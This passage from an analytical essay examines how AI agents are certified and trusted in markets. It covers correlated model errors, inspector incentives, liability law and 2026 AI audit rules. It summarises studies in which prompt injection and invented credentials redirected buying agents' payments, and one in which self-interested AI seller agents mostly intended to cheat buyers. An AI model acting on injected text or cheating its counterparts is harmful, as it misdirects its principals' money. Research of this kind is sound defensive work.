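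More recent experiments also found that models' errors are correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, although some of the answers may have been in the models' training data. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. A majority vote among five programs achieved only 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when all five came from the same model. Mixing models therefore helps, but less than the number of companies behind them would suggest, as *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out.

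Copies of a single model add very little. If the errors of *n* forecasters have a correlation of *ρ* with each other, averaging their forecasts is as good as averaging

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average *ρ* of 0.68 between agents running the same model, so ten of them are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. However many copies join, the number never exceeds 1/0.68, or about 1.5.

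The worst arrangement is an AI inspector that runs on the same model as the agent it examines. Suppose the model wrongly puts a certain kind of folding chair in the tariff category for camping gear. The supplier's agent files the wrong category, and the inspector works out the category itself and gets the same result. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too, and so overrated models less accurate than itself, particularly ones from its own company.

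In the customs market, suppose half of the 300 unreliable suppliers are unreliable because of mistakes in the model they rent, and the inspector runs on the same model and passes all 150 of them. It still passes only 10% of the other 150. That makes 165 unreliable suppliers with a certificate instead of 30, and the wholesaler's gain falls from 16.95 per supplier to 3.45. Adding more inspectors that run on the same model can't reduce the number of unreliable suppliers with a certificate below 150.

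A different model would help somewhat, but a different kind of evidence should help more. The inspector can compare the agent's categories with the customs office's past decisions, which no model produced. Kim and colleagues likewise recommend measuring a grader's error rate against known correct answers, separately for each model it grades. A second inspector could then check the agent's permissions and escrow arrangements, where she is unlikely to repeat a mistake about folding chairs.

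### Every inspector is another possible leak

Each additional inspector also sees the supplier's secrets. If each has a 2% chance of leaking the supplier's classification method, the chance of a leak is 4% with two inspectors and 21.5% with twelve. For a method worth 20,000 to the supplier, a second inspector adds almost 400 in expected losses, nearly as much as her fee.

Secure enclaves have the same problem. Schnabl and colleagues note that an audit can run separately on several makers' hardware, so that each customer can rely on the maker it trusts. But this puts the model and the test questions in every enclave, and an attacker needs to break into only one to steal them. Blockchains are an extreme case. They protect a computation from tampering by having many computers agree on the result. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* points out that they don't by themselves keep the computation confidential.

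So copying the secret makes it harder to fake the result and easier to steal the secret. Splitting the secret avoids the second problem.

### Splitting a secret among enclave providers

Stephenson and colleagues propose dividing a secret into encrypted shares and giving each to a different enclave provider. Any *k* providers can reconstruct the secret together, but fewer than *k* learn nothing about it. With five providers and *k* = 3, the secret survives if two go out of business, and three would have to conspire to steal it.

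Whether the providers would conspire depends on what they stand to gain. Suppose the secret is worth *ω* to the conspirators, who split the proceeds equally. Each provider has to breach its own enclave to get its share of the secret, and each breach has a probability *p* of being detected, independently of the others. If even one is detected, every conspirator pays a penalty *C* and gets nothing.

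All *k* breaches go unnoticed with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. A conspirator therefore expects to gain

(1 − *p*)^*k* × *ω*/*k* − (1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*) × *C*.

The secret is safe as long as this is no more than zero, which means

*ω* ≤ *k*(1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*) / (1 − *p*)^*k* × *C*.

With *p* = 0.1, one provider can safely hold a secret worth up to 0.11*C* (0.1/0.9 = 0.11). With three providers, the limit is 1.12*C* (3 × 0.271/0.729 = 1.12). The limit rises about tenfold because a larger conspiracy is more likely to be caught and each member gets a smaller share. Protecting the supplier's method, worth 20,000, would require a penalty of 180,000 for a single provider, or about 18,000 for each of three.

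Stephenson and colleagues give the same final formula, but earlier in their paper they write the probability of detection as *p*^*k*. That would be the probability of detecting every breach, when detecting one is enough. If it were correct, a secret would be less safe with three providers than with one.

The formula depends heavily on breaches being detected independently. If the same monitoring system watches all three providers and either catches all of them or none, the probability of detection stays at 0.1, and the limit falls from 1.12*C* to 0.33*C*. The limit could also be higher than the formula gives, if conspiracies are harder to hide than separate breaches. Stephenson and colleagues assume this in their own estimate, in which three providers can protect a secret worth about $1 billion even though each breach has only a 0.5% chance of detection. If detection were independent, their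 other figures would give a limit of about $340 million.

The formula also applies only to providers with something to lose. An outside attacker who finds a flaw in a chip that all three providers use can steal all three shares without incurring *C*. The providers should therefore use chips from different makers.

Splitting an agent into shares held by several providers keeps it secret while it is stored. To inspect it, someone must either reassemble it in one enclave or have the providers use multi-party computation, which lets them compute on the shares without combining them but is much slower. Splitting also doesn't improve the verdict, because the inspector can still misjudge the agent even if the providers keep it secret.

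### Checking one inspector instead of hiring many

Several designs try to make a single inspector more trustworthy. Mittal proposes re-runnable tests, bonds and scoring by outcomes, along with consulting several inspectors at once. ERC-8004's validation registry allows staked validators, who put up a deposit.

| Design | What keeps the inspector honest | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Notary | Anyone can re-run her published test | A flattering choice of test, or a test she can't publish |
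| Bond | She forfeits a deposit if a re-run shows that she inflated a result | Bribes worth more than the expected loss |
| Staked validators | Validators who disagree with the majority lose their deposits | Errors that the majority shares, or collusion |
| Random re-inspection | Another inspector repeats some of her work, chosen by lot | Most of her honest mistakes |
| Scoring by outcomes | Counterparts compare her verdicts with later results | Bribes taken before enough results arrive |

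Somebody needs to check the notary's work, but each wholesaler would prefer that another paid to re-run her tests. Nobody else can re-run the test orders while she has to keep them secret. She could, however, publish a hash of the orders on the day of the inspection and the orders themselves a year later, once she has stopped using them. An invented result would eventually be discovered, but a dishonest agent would have had a year to use its certificate.

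A bond has to be large to deter bribes. A cheat would pay up to 4,000 for a pass. If someone re-runs one inspection in ten and always recognises a false result, the inspector has to risk losing 40,000 for refusing to be the better choice. Setting aside that much for each certificate would cost her 4,000 a year at an interest rate of 10%, eight times the price of an inspection. She could afford a single bond of 40,000 covering all her certificates, but then she could sell ten passes for 40,000 in total, with a 65% chance of being caught and an expected loss of only 26,000.

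An honest inspector also makes mistakes, and about 4.3% of the suppliers she passes are unreliable. If she forfeited 40,000 for each one that the re-runs found, she would have to raise her fee by about 173. She should therefore lose the bond only for lying. This requires trusting whoever does the re-run to tell a lie from a mistake, and that person can take bribes too.

Staked validators earn money by agreeing with each other, so they are rewarded for being right only when most of them are right. If most run the same model and pass an agent with the folding-chair fault, a validator who reports the fault loses her deposit and may vote with the majority next time. One owner can also control many validators. If one owner controls 40% of the validators and the registry picks five at random, that owner has a majority 32% of the time. Validators also have to see what they are checking, so this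 design suits public work better than a supplier's private instructions.

Random re-inspection of one certificate in ten adds only 50 to the cost of each, compared with 500 for a full second inspection. It can deter an inspector from selling passes, especially if she doesn't know who will repeat her work. But it catches few honest mistakes. Of the 30 unreliable suppliers she passes, a re-inspector would look at three on average and catch two or three, or none if the re-inspector misses the same faults she did.

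Mittal puts the most weight on outcomes, because counterparts can see them without trusting another authority. An inspector whose suppliers fail more often than she predicted loses credibility. Mittal concedes that an inspector and a supplier who collude can still profit in the short run. In the customs market, a fine for a wrong category may arrive a year after the order, and wholesalers never learn how a rejected agent would have performed.

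Mittal also argues that a corrupt inspector does limited damage, since counterparts can go back to testing agents themselves. That is reasonable for small, repeated jobs. The argument is weaker for a wholesaler that pays in advance, since a dishonest agent can pass a small test order and then cheat on a larger one.

Outcomes are also an easy way to test whether two inspectors make independent errors. If they do, suppliers with a pass from both should be 99.5% reliable, and a wholesaler should lose its money on about one order in 200. If they make the same errors, the figures are 95.7% and about one order in 23. If wholesalers pool the results of 50 orders, each with a different supplier that both inspectors passed, they would see two or more losses less than 3% of the time with independent inspectors and 64% of the time with inspectors who make the same errors. The wholesalers don't need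 to know which models the inspectors use or how they work.

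## Would AI counterparts read certificates correctly?

The calculations so far assume that the wholesaler's agent pays after a genuine pass and declines the deal otherwise. But that agent is built on a language model, which might accept a forged certificate or ignore a genuine one.

Suppose it needs documents for a shipment of medicines, and a supplier shows it a certificate for "prepaid customs work up to 100". To use the certificate properly, the agent has to do three things:

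- Verify that the signature is valid, that the certificate is current, and that it belongs to this supplier. Ordinary software can do this and will get the same answer every time.
- Judge whether the scope covers the order. The price is easy to compare with 100, but the inspector may have tested the supplier only on furniture.
- Judge how far to trust the inspector. A certificate from an inspector who sells passes looks just like one from an honest inspector.

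### Invented awards

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft researchers Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested how buying agents respond to false credentials in a simulated market. Customers' agents looked for restaurants and contractors, questioned the businesses' agents, and paid for the offer they preferred. Some businesses' descriptions listed invented credentials, such as a place in the Michelin Guide and an A+ hygiene rating. Others used made-up reviews, scare stories about competitors, or prompt injection, which here meant text posing as a system instruction to choose that business.

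The researchers counted how many payments, out of a possible three, went to manipulative businesses. The average was usually below one when GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash was the buyer. Sonnet 4.5 hardly reacted to any of the manipulation, while Gemini's average rose to 1.6 under the stronger prompt injection in the restaurant market. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B were much worse at resisting manipulation, and prompt injection often redirected all their payments. The invented credentials also worked on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B.

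These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results are already out of date. They suggest that better models are harder to fool with a false award, but that may hold only for familiar tricks. *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, a follow-up by Huang, Payne and colleagues, describes Sonnet 4.5 as nearly immune to the earlier attacks but reports that stranger ones can still succeed.

The false credentials were also plain text with no signature, so a signature check would have exposed every one. Bansal and colleagues found another weakness that a signature check would not have fixed: every model strongly favoured the first offer it received. Depending on the model and market, agents accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever took the third. An agent that behaves this way doesn't compare certificates, so a dishonest supplier with a poor certificate would beat an honest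 supplier with a better certificate by replying first.

### How much weight agents give a badge

AI agents can give even a genuine badge too much or too little weight. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed shopping agents pages of eight products from a mock online store and asked them to buy one. They generated 500 pages for each of eight product categories and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and badges, so any effect of a badge came from the badge, not the product's quality.

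The table shows what happened to a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen with an "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Chosen with a "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Price increase that "Overall Pick" would offset | 92% | 65% | 138% |

The models had some reason to respond to the badge, since a store's recommendation may well be informative, and people respond to such badges too. But nobody told the models how accurate the badge was, and different models gave it very different weights. Gemini would have paid more than twice the price for a badged product. The right weight for an inspector's pass depends on her false-pass rate, which an agent can't work out from the word "pass".

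The badge still had a large effect when the agents got a plain list of product data instead of a web page, so better-structured certificates may not solve the problem. Telling the agents to put price first weakened the effect substantially. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also reports consumer-choice experiments and concludes that AI agents are strongly biased choosers.

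Agents can also misread plain numbers. When Allouah and colleagues rated one product 0.1 stars higher than seven otherwise identical ones, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 15% of the time. An agent could make the same mistake with a certificate that reports a measured result.

### Reading a seller's incentives

Sometimes a buyer can work out from an offer whether the seller has a reason to cheat. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) tested whether AI agents do this, with GPT-5.1 playing four sellers and four buyers in a market for repairs. Each buyer is equally likely to have a big or a small problem, and only the seller can tell which. The big repair costs the seller 6 and fixes either problem, while the small one costs 2 and fixes only a small problem. A working repair is worth 10 to the buyer, who gets 1.6 by staying out of the market.

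In one version, buyers could verify which repair they had received, so a seller couldn't do the small one and charge for the big one. Sellers with no stated goal charged about 4 for the small repair and 7 for the big one, making a profit of 2 on the small repair and 1 on the big one. At those prices, a seller earns the most by always doing the small repair, which fixes the problem half the time. All the buyers accepted, even though each could expect only 0.5 × 10 − 4 = 1, less than it would get by staying out.

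Sellers told to maximise their own earnings asked for about 5 for one repair and 9 for the other. They would have earned 3 on either, so they had no reason to choose the wrong one. A buyer could expect to gain 10 − 7 = 3 if the seller was honest, but no buyer accepted. Refusing turned out to be sensible, because most of these sellers intended to cheat anyway, but Erlei and Meub conclude that the buyers were responding mainly to price levels and not to incentives.

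The most reliable remedy was liability, a rule that sellers had to fix the problem. Under this rule, every buyer traded, whatever goal the sellers had. Erlei and Meub also ran longer games of 16 rounds and compared the results with a 2011 experiment in which people played almost the same game. Verification raised the share of the possible gains that people achieved from 13% to 34%, but lowered it from 47% to 9% for agents with no stated goal.

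Letting buyers recognise sellers from earlier rounds also had mixed effects. It raised the buyers' total earnings from 103 to 184 when sellers had no stated goal, but cut them from 160 to 55 when sellers were self-interested. The buyers would have earned 102 by staying out of the market.

This was one model playing one game, and newer models may reason better about incentives. But a certification scheme that works for human buyers may not work for their agents, so its designers should test it with the agents that will read the certificates.

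### People and partial labels

People misread labels as well. In an experiment by Erlei, Cau and colleagues (*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, 2026), 330 people each made 30 decisions about skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems. Three, six or nine of the ten were "lemons", designed to be right only 15% of the time. The others were right 90% of the time, and the researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own.

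Some participants saw no information about the systems. Others saw an accuracy label (partial disclosure), which was high for every good system and for a third of the lemons. Another group faced nine lemons and also saw the quality of each system's training data, which identified the good system with certainty (full disclosure).

Partial disclosure didn't change how often people used an AI system, but it helped them choose better systems. People made ten decisions and earned 30 coins for each correct one. Partial disclosure raised their total earnings by about 36 coins with three lemons and 24 with six. With nine lemons, the gain of 8 coins was too small to distinguish from chance.

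In that last market, three of the four systems with a high label were lemons, so a system with a high label was right only about 34% of the time (0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 15%). People would have done better on their own, but they still handed over about a third of their decisions, with or without labels.

With full disclosure, people made the opposite mistake. They could see which system was right 90% of the time, but gave it only 57.7% of their decisions. If the wholesaler acted on only 57.7% of passes, the inspector's value to it would fall from 16.95 per supplier to 9.78. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and distrust of AI as possible reasons. These may not apply to an AI agent, but it could still give a good certificate too little weight.

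### When a badge replaces other checks

A certificate can make a counterpart less careful. Suppose the wholesaler used to pay through escrow, but its agent now skips escrow for certified suppliers to save the fee of 2. The table compares the wholesaler's gain per supplier inspected, before the cost of inspection, if it deals with every certified supplier.

| False-pass rate | Certificate only | Certificate and escrow |
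|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16.95 | 18.41 |
| 50% | 4.95 | 17.57 |
| 100% | −10.05 | 16.52 |

Dropping escrow costs the wholesaler only 1.46 while the inspector is honest, so the wholesaler may not notice the mistake. It loses far more if the inspector begins selling passes. The agent should therefore keep its cheap precautions even when a supplier has an excellent certificate. This is hard to justify to an owner who bought the agent to save money, because the precautions will seem unnecessary in most months.

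### Many agents making the same mistake

Many wholesalers may use the same purchasing agent. Suppose forty wholesalers receive a misleading certificate, and each one's agent has a 5% chance of accepting it. If the agents' errors are independent, two wholesalers on average lose their 100, and more than six do only about once in 300 cases. Early victims may also have time to warn the others.

If all forty agents run the same model and respond identically, the expected number of victims is still two, but the cheat has a one in twenty chance of taking all 4,000. A cheat can also buy the same purchasing agent and practise on it beforehand, which makes the chance of success much higher than 5%.

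Identical agents can make similar choices, as Erlei and Meub's markets show. In the 16-round games without verification or recognisable sellers, when the sellers had no stated goal, those that attracted any customers averaged 3.0 of the four buyers. In the human experiment the figure was 1.5. Much of this crowding came from buyers chasing low prices, but agents that all trust the same badge could crowd towards one supplier too.

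Using different models would help, as it does with inspectors, but all three models that Allouah and colleagues tested favoured products with the "Overall Pick" badge. An update can also change the behaviour of many agents at once. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring products in the bottom row to favouring those in the top row.

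### Leaving the checks to fixed rules

The wholesaler can have a small program do much of this work instead of the language model. The program could control the agent's payments and release money only if the supplier has a current certificate, signed by an accepted inspector, for at least the amount of the order. Bansal and colleagues' false awards would have failed this test however strongly they affected the model's choice. Prompt injection couldn't get money to an uncertified supplier either, though it could still steer the agent towards the wrong certified one. The program could also require escrow for every order above a certain amount, so that the agent couldn't skip this step.

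Scope is harder to reduce to rules. The inspector could list the tariff codes she tested, and the program could compare them with the order's code. But somebody has to choose that code first, and a sofa with a built-in heating pad might count as furniture or as an electrical appliance.

*Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) describes a compromise for shopping agents. A separate, cheaper model reads the shopper's concern and the product information, but not the instructions that push the agent to complete the purchase. If it judges the evidence insufficient, a controller lets the agent go no further than asking for confirmation. The agent can't override the limit, but a language model still decides when the limit applies.

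That decision doesn't always have to be very accurate. Suppose a certified supplier is no better than average at work outside its certificate's scope. The wholesaler then gains 24.4 on average if the certificate covers the order and loses 9 if it doesn't. With *s* for the chance that the order is covered, it should pay if

24.4*s* > 9(1 − *s*), or *s* > 27%.

The agent can accept a fair amount of doubt about a certificate's scope. But owners who know this will prefer vague certificates, so the inspector should refuse to write them.

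Deciding how far to trust the inspector is the hardest part to automate. A program can use her false-pass rate to calculate how much weight to give her pass, but it needs a credible source for that rate. The firm that keeps the purchasing agent's list of accepted inspectors could estimate it from customers' pooled results. A new inspector has no results to pool, so people at the firm would have to decide whether to accept her. If they chose badly, every agent using the list would trust her at once, but the firm could correct them all by removing her from it.

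## Who answers when a certificate is wrong?

Suppose the wholesaler's agent checks a genuine certificate and pays the 100, but the documents never arrive. The wholesaler can sue the supplier, but a dishonest one will probably have moved the money by then. The inspector is easier to find and may have insurance. But the supplier hired her, so the wholesaler usually has no contract with her and may never have seen her terms.

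### Grounds for suing an inspector

The wholesaler could sue in contract if the inspector's agreement with the supplier gave rights to counterparts, or if the inspector made an agreement with everyone who downloads a certificate. Inspectors tend to use the terms of these agreements to limit what they owe. Under a typical disclaimer, the verdict is an opinion and not a guarantee, it applies to the agent only as it was on the day of the inspection, only the client may rely on it, and damages are capped at the inspector's fee. If the fee was 500 and forty wholesalers had each lost 100, each would get back 12.50.

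Without a contract, the wholesaler's best claim is usually for negligent misstatement, a careless statement that causes a loss to someone who reasonably relied on it. Britain's House of Lords recognised this claim in *Hedley Byrne v Heller* in 1963. An advertising agency had given a client credit after the client's bank vouched for the client, and lost money when the client failed. The judges held that a bank could owe a duty of care to someone who wasn't its customer. The agency still lost the case, because the bank had given its reference "without responsibility".

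Courts have worried about how far such a duty might reach. The American judge Benjamin Cardozo warned in 1931 that accountants could face liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". A claimant therefore usually has to show that the inspector knew what sort of person would rely on her statement, and for what purpose. A narrow certificate helps, since "prepaid customs work up to 100" with an expiry date fixes the purpose, amount and time. The wholesaler's agent should also keep a copy of the certificate and a record of having checked it.

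Product law makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were careful. New EU rules extend this to software put on the market from 9 December 2026. They compensate individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data, so a firm that lost a prepayment couldn't claim under them. The inspector also isn't the agent's manufacturer. In 1969 a California appeal court considered the case of a woman who had slipped in shoes carrying *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal. It let her sue the magazine for negligent misrepresentation but refused to hold it liable as if it were a manufacturer.

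A statute can also give rights directly to people who rely on a certificate. The EU's eIDAS regulation does this for electronic signatures and some website certificates. A certifier that negligently breaks the regulation's rules is liable to anyone it harms, whether or not they are its customer. A certifier with official "qualified" status has to prove that it wasn't negligent. Any certifier can limit its liability by stating limits on the certificate's use that outsiders can recognise. A similar law for agents' certificates would suit the wholesaler, although few firms would go to court over 100.

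### The PIP breast implants

The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. European law required a notified body, a private inspector designated by a national authority, to approve PIP's quality system. PIP hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland, which made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance. French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010. PIP went into liquidation, so patients sued TÜV.

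One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, claimed €40,000 in Germany. She argued that TÜV would have found the fraud if it had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2017 that the inspections were meant to protect patients, but that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the implants or read business records. The notified body did have to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that the implants might not meet the requirements. The court left the question of whether patients could claim damages to national law. Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim that June, because nothing showed that TÜV had such evidence.

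French patients did better. In 2018 France's highest civil court overturned a judgment that had cleared TÜV, and in May 2021, eleven years after the discovery, the Paris Court of Appeal held that TÜV had been negligent and owed compensation to some of the women. TÜV maintained that PIP had deceived it too.

The wholesaler's case would be weaker than the patients', because the patients suffered physical harm and the law required the inspection to protect them, whereas the wholesaler lost only money and the supplier chose to be inspected. The ruling on warning signs is more useful to the wholesaler. If several wholesalers tell the customs inspector that their documents never came and she leaves the certificate in place, she will have trouble arguing that she took reasonable care. Europe has also raised the standard for medical devices by requiring notified bodies to make a surprise visit at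 least once every five years.

### Ratings as opinions

Rating agencies defended their ratings as opinions about the future, which gave them some free-speech protection in the United States. In 2013 the Justice Department sued S&P for fraud, arguing that S&P had lied when it called its ratings independent and objective. S&P replied that such claims were too vague for anyone to rely on, but the judge let the case proceed. In February 2015 S&P paid $1.375 billion to settle with the federal government, 19 states and the District of Columbia. It agreed to a statement of facts but did not admit breaking the law.

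That money went to governments. The Californian pension fund CalPERS, which had sued separately, got $125 million, but the settlement gave other investors no right to compensation. In Australia, a group of local councils won damages from S&P though they had no contract with it. They had bought complex notes that S&P rated AAA and had lost most of their money. The Federal Court found in 2012 that S&P owed a duty of care to such buyers, and an appeal court agreed in 2014.

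The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 tried to make American rating agencies easier to sue. It let investors bring a claim by alleging facts that strongly suggested an agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate. It also ended agencies' exemption from liability as experts when an issuer printed their ratings in a prospectus. The agencies responded by refusing to let issuers print them. Because securities regulations required ratings in the prospectuses of many asset-backed securities, new public issues of these securities stalled in July 2010. Within days, the regulator said it would not enforce the requirement, and in November it extended this policy indefinitely, which allowed agencies to keep avoiding liability as experts by withholding their consent.

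Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang (2015) found that after the act, agencies gave corporate bonds lower ratings and issued more false warnings, and investors learned less from their downgrades. They found no evidence that ratings had become more accurate. The act may not explain all of this, because the years after a financial crisis are unusual, but the pattern is what one would expect from inspectors protecting themselves.

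### How liability changes an inspector's work

The customs market shows both effects. Suppose the inspector has to repay every wholesaler that loses money on a supplier she passed. Each cheat she passes takes a total of 4,000 from forty wholesalers, and she passes 30 cheats per 1,000 inspections, so she owes an average of 120 per inspection. If spending another 50 per inspection would halve her false-pass rate, she would do it, because her expected bill would fall by 60. If only half of the victims claimed, she would save just 30 and wouldn't do the extra work.

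However, she pays for wrong passes but not for wrong fails. Suppose she has examined a supplier and thinks it 95% likely to be reliable. Each wholesaler would gain 0.95 × 30 − 0.05 × 100 = 23.5 on average by dealing with it. But she has already collected her fee, so failing the supplier costs her nothing, while passing it costs her 0.05 × 4,000 = 200 on average. She would fail every supplier if she didn't need to attract future applicants.

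A negligence rule removes much of this problem, since the inspector owes nothing if she was careful. But a court would have to decide what counts as careful work, and there is no settled method for inspecting most properties of an agent. Slater and colleagues got very different scores for the same model by changing the test's set-up, and none of those scores was necessarily the result of careless work. The inspector may respond by certifying only what she can defend in court, such as the agent's spending limit.

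She also needs a limit on her total liability. If a bad update ruins 200 certified suppliers that rent the same model, their customers lose 800,000, eight times what she earns in a year from 200 inspections. Few people would become inspectors on those terms. A limit printed on each certificate would at least let the wholesaler know how much it could recover, and the inspector could buy insurance or post a bond for that amount.

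### The AI laws in December 2026

Lawmakers have begun to regulate AI inspectors, but they have mostly focused on the leading developers and the public, not on firms that deal with other firms' agents.

| Rules | Who approves the inspector | What can happen to a bad one | What a counterpart gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | A state agency, if the inspector applies | Loss of official status | No new right to sue |
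| California AB 1405 | The same agency, through a compulsory registry | Removal and referral to the Attorney General | A place to report misconduct |
| Illinois SB 315 | Nobody; the developer hires the auditor | No licence to lose | No right to sue under the act |
| EU AI Act | A national authority | Restriction, suspension or loss of status | A right to complain to a regulator |
| White House accord | Nobody; the company chooses | The company can replace it | Nothing enforceable |

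California's SB 813 creates independent verification organisations (IVOs), auditors that a state agency recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO for reasons such as conflicts of interest, misleading reports and poor cybersecurity. Using an IVO is voluntary, and an IVO may take market-rate fees from the company it assesses as long as they don't depend on the result.

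If a company that passed such an audit is later sued over harm from its AI, the court may consider the audit but need not treat it as decisive. Under an earlier version of the bill, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if a certified model caused injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. A wrong certificate would then have led people to use the model and made it harder for victims to sue.

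AB 1405 covers auditors more widely. From January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an audit of the AI controls that state law requires must register first, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors must keep their evidence for ten years, which could help someone suing them, and must describe what they couldn't examine. But they deliver the report to the company they audited, and that company could hide a bad report from its customers. The law usually wouldn't cover a private inspection of the customs supplier.

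Governor Gavin Newsom has since brought some of the work forward. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) gives new deadlines of 1 May 2027 for the IVO criteria and 1 December 2027 for key work on the registry.

Illinois requires audits but doesn't license auditors. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, explain that SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance each year from 1 January 2028. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) describes California, not Illinois, as the first state to regulate who may do such audits. Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce SB 315, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.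 LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) reports that the act includes rules on publishing audit results, so those who deal with an agent may at least be able to read something about the model it uses.

The EU AI Act uses notified bodies, as the law on implants did. They must be independent of the companies they assess and carry liability insurance unless the state takes on their liability. If a national authority withdraws a body's status, certificates it issued properly can stay valid for nine months under certain conditions, which gives their holders time to find another inspector. The act gives people who relied on a certificate no claim against the notified body, so they would have to sue under national law, as PIP's patients did.

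Most systems classed as high-risk under the act don't need a notified body, because their makers may do the assessment themselves. The main exceptions are some biometric systems and products such as medical devices that already needed outside approval. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An agent that prepares customs documents for a wholesaler would probably not count as high-risk.

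Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. It calls for an outside auditor or evaluator who reports to an independent committee of the company's board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or a single way of testing. Desai warns that customers might mistake an auditor's limited findings for a broader endorsement. The accord offers no remedy to customers who make that mistake.

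### Licences and regulatory markets

Licensing can keep out the worst inspectors. In the earlier market with twenty inspectors, revoking one licence would have stopped the inspector who passed anyone who paid. But counterparts may stop checking an inspector's record once she has a licence, and official reliance on credit ratings had a similar effect. California has to publish a statement that its IVO criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system, but a purchasing agent could easily give the state's designation more weight than it deserves.

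BSA, the software industry's trade association, objected that SB 813 risked favouring particular methods too early and making an IVO seem necessary where other checks would work better. Its members would pay some of the cost of audits, but the first objection is reasonable because the methods are changing so quickly. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology pointed out another weakness of compulsory audits, telling Jefferson Public Radio that organisations assessed only to satisfy a law tend to do the minimum.

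Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed "regulatory markets" in 2023. The government would set the outcomes, license private regulators, and require AI companies to buy regulation from one of them. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and would lose their licences if they didn't achieve the outcomes. A related proposal from the non-profit Fathom would make participation voluntary and give developers who take part some protection from lawsuits.

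Scholl argues that licensed verifiers would compete on speed and price and do only what the government required. The rating agencies had official recognition too, and their penalties came about a decade late and never threatened their survival. He adds that governments have avoided putting large accounting firms out of business, and that after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, its accountants paid a fine of just $745,000. Some customers might prefer a lenient verifier, because much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people.

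How serious this is depends on how soon the government can observe the outcome. In the customs market, it could use wholesalers' pooled results to find an inspector who sold many passes. A government can't count catastrophes caused by leading AI models in the same way, so it would have to judge the verifiers' methods instead, which would reduce the promised freedom to experiment.

Hadfield was also one of the four experts who advised Newsom on the recommendations he released on 18 November 2026. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the experts want California to license auditors and revoke the licences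 of those that lack independence or expertise. They also suggest the state consider assigning auditors to companies, much as in the Gujarat experiment. These are proposals for new legislation and cover only catastrophic risks.

Scholl argues that assigning auditors at random would remove the competition that is supposed to improve their methods. But the state could assign more work to auditors that catch more planted faults in blind tests. They would then compete on accuracy, and the companies they inspect would still have no say in who got the job.
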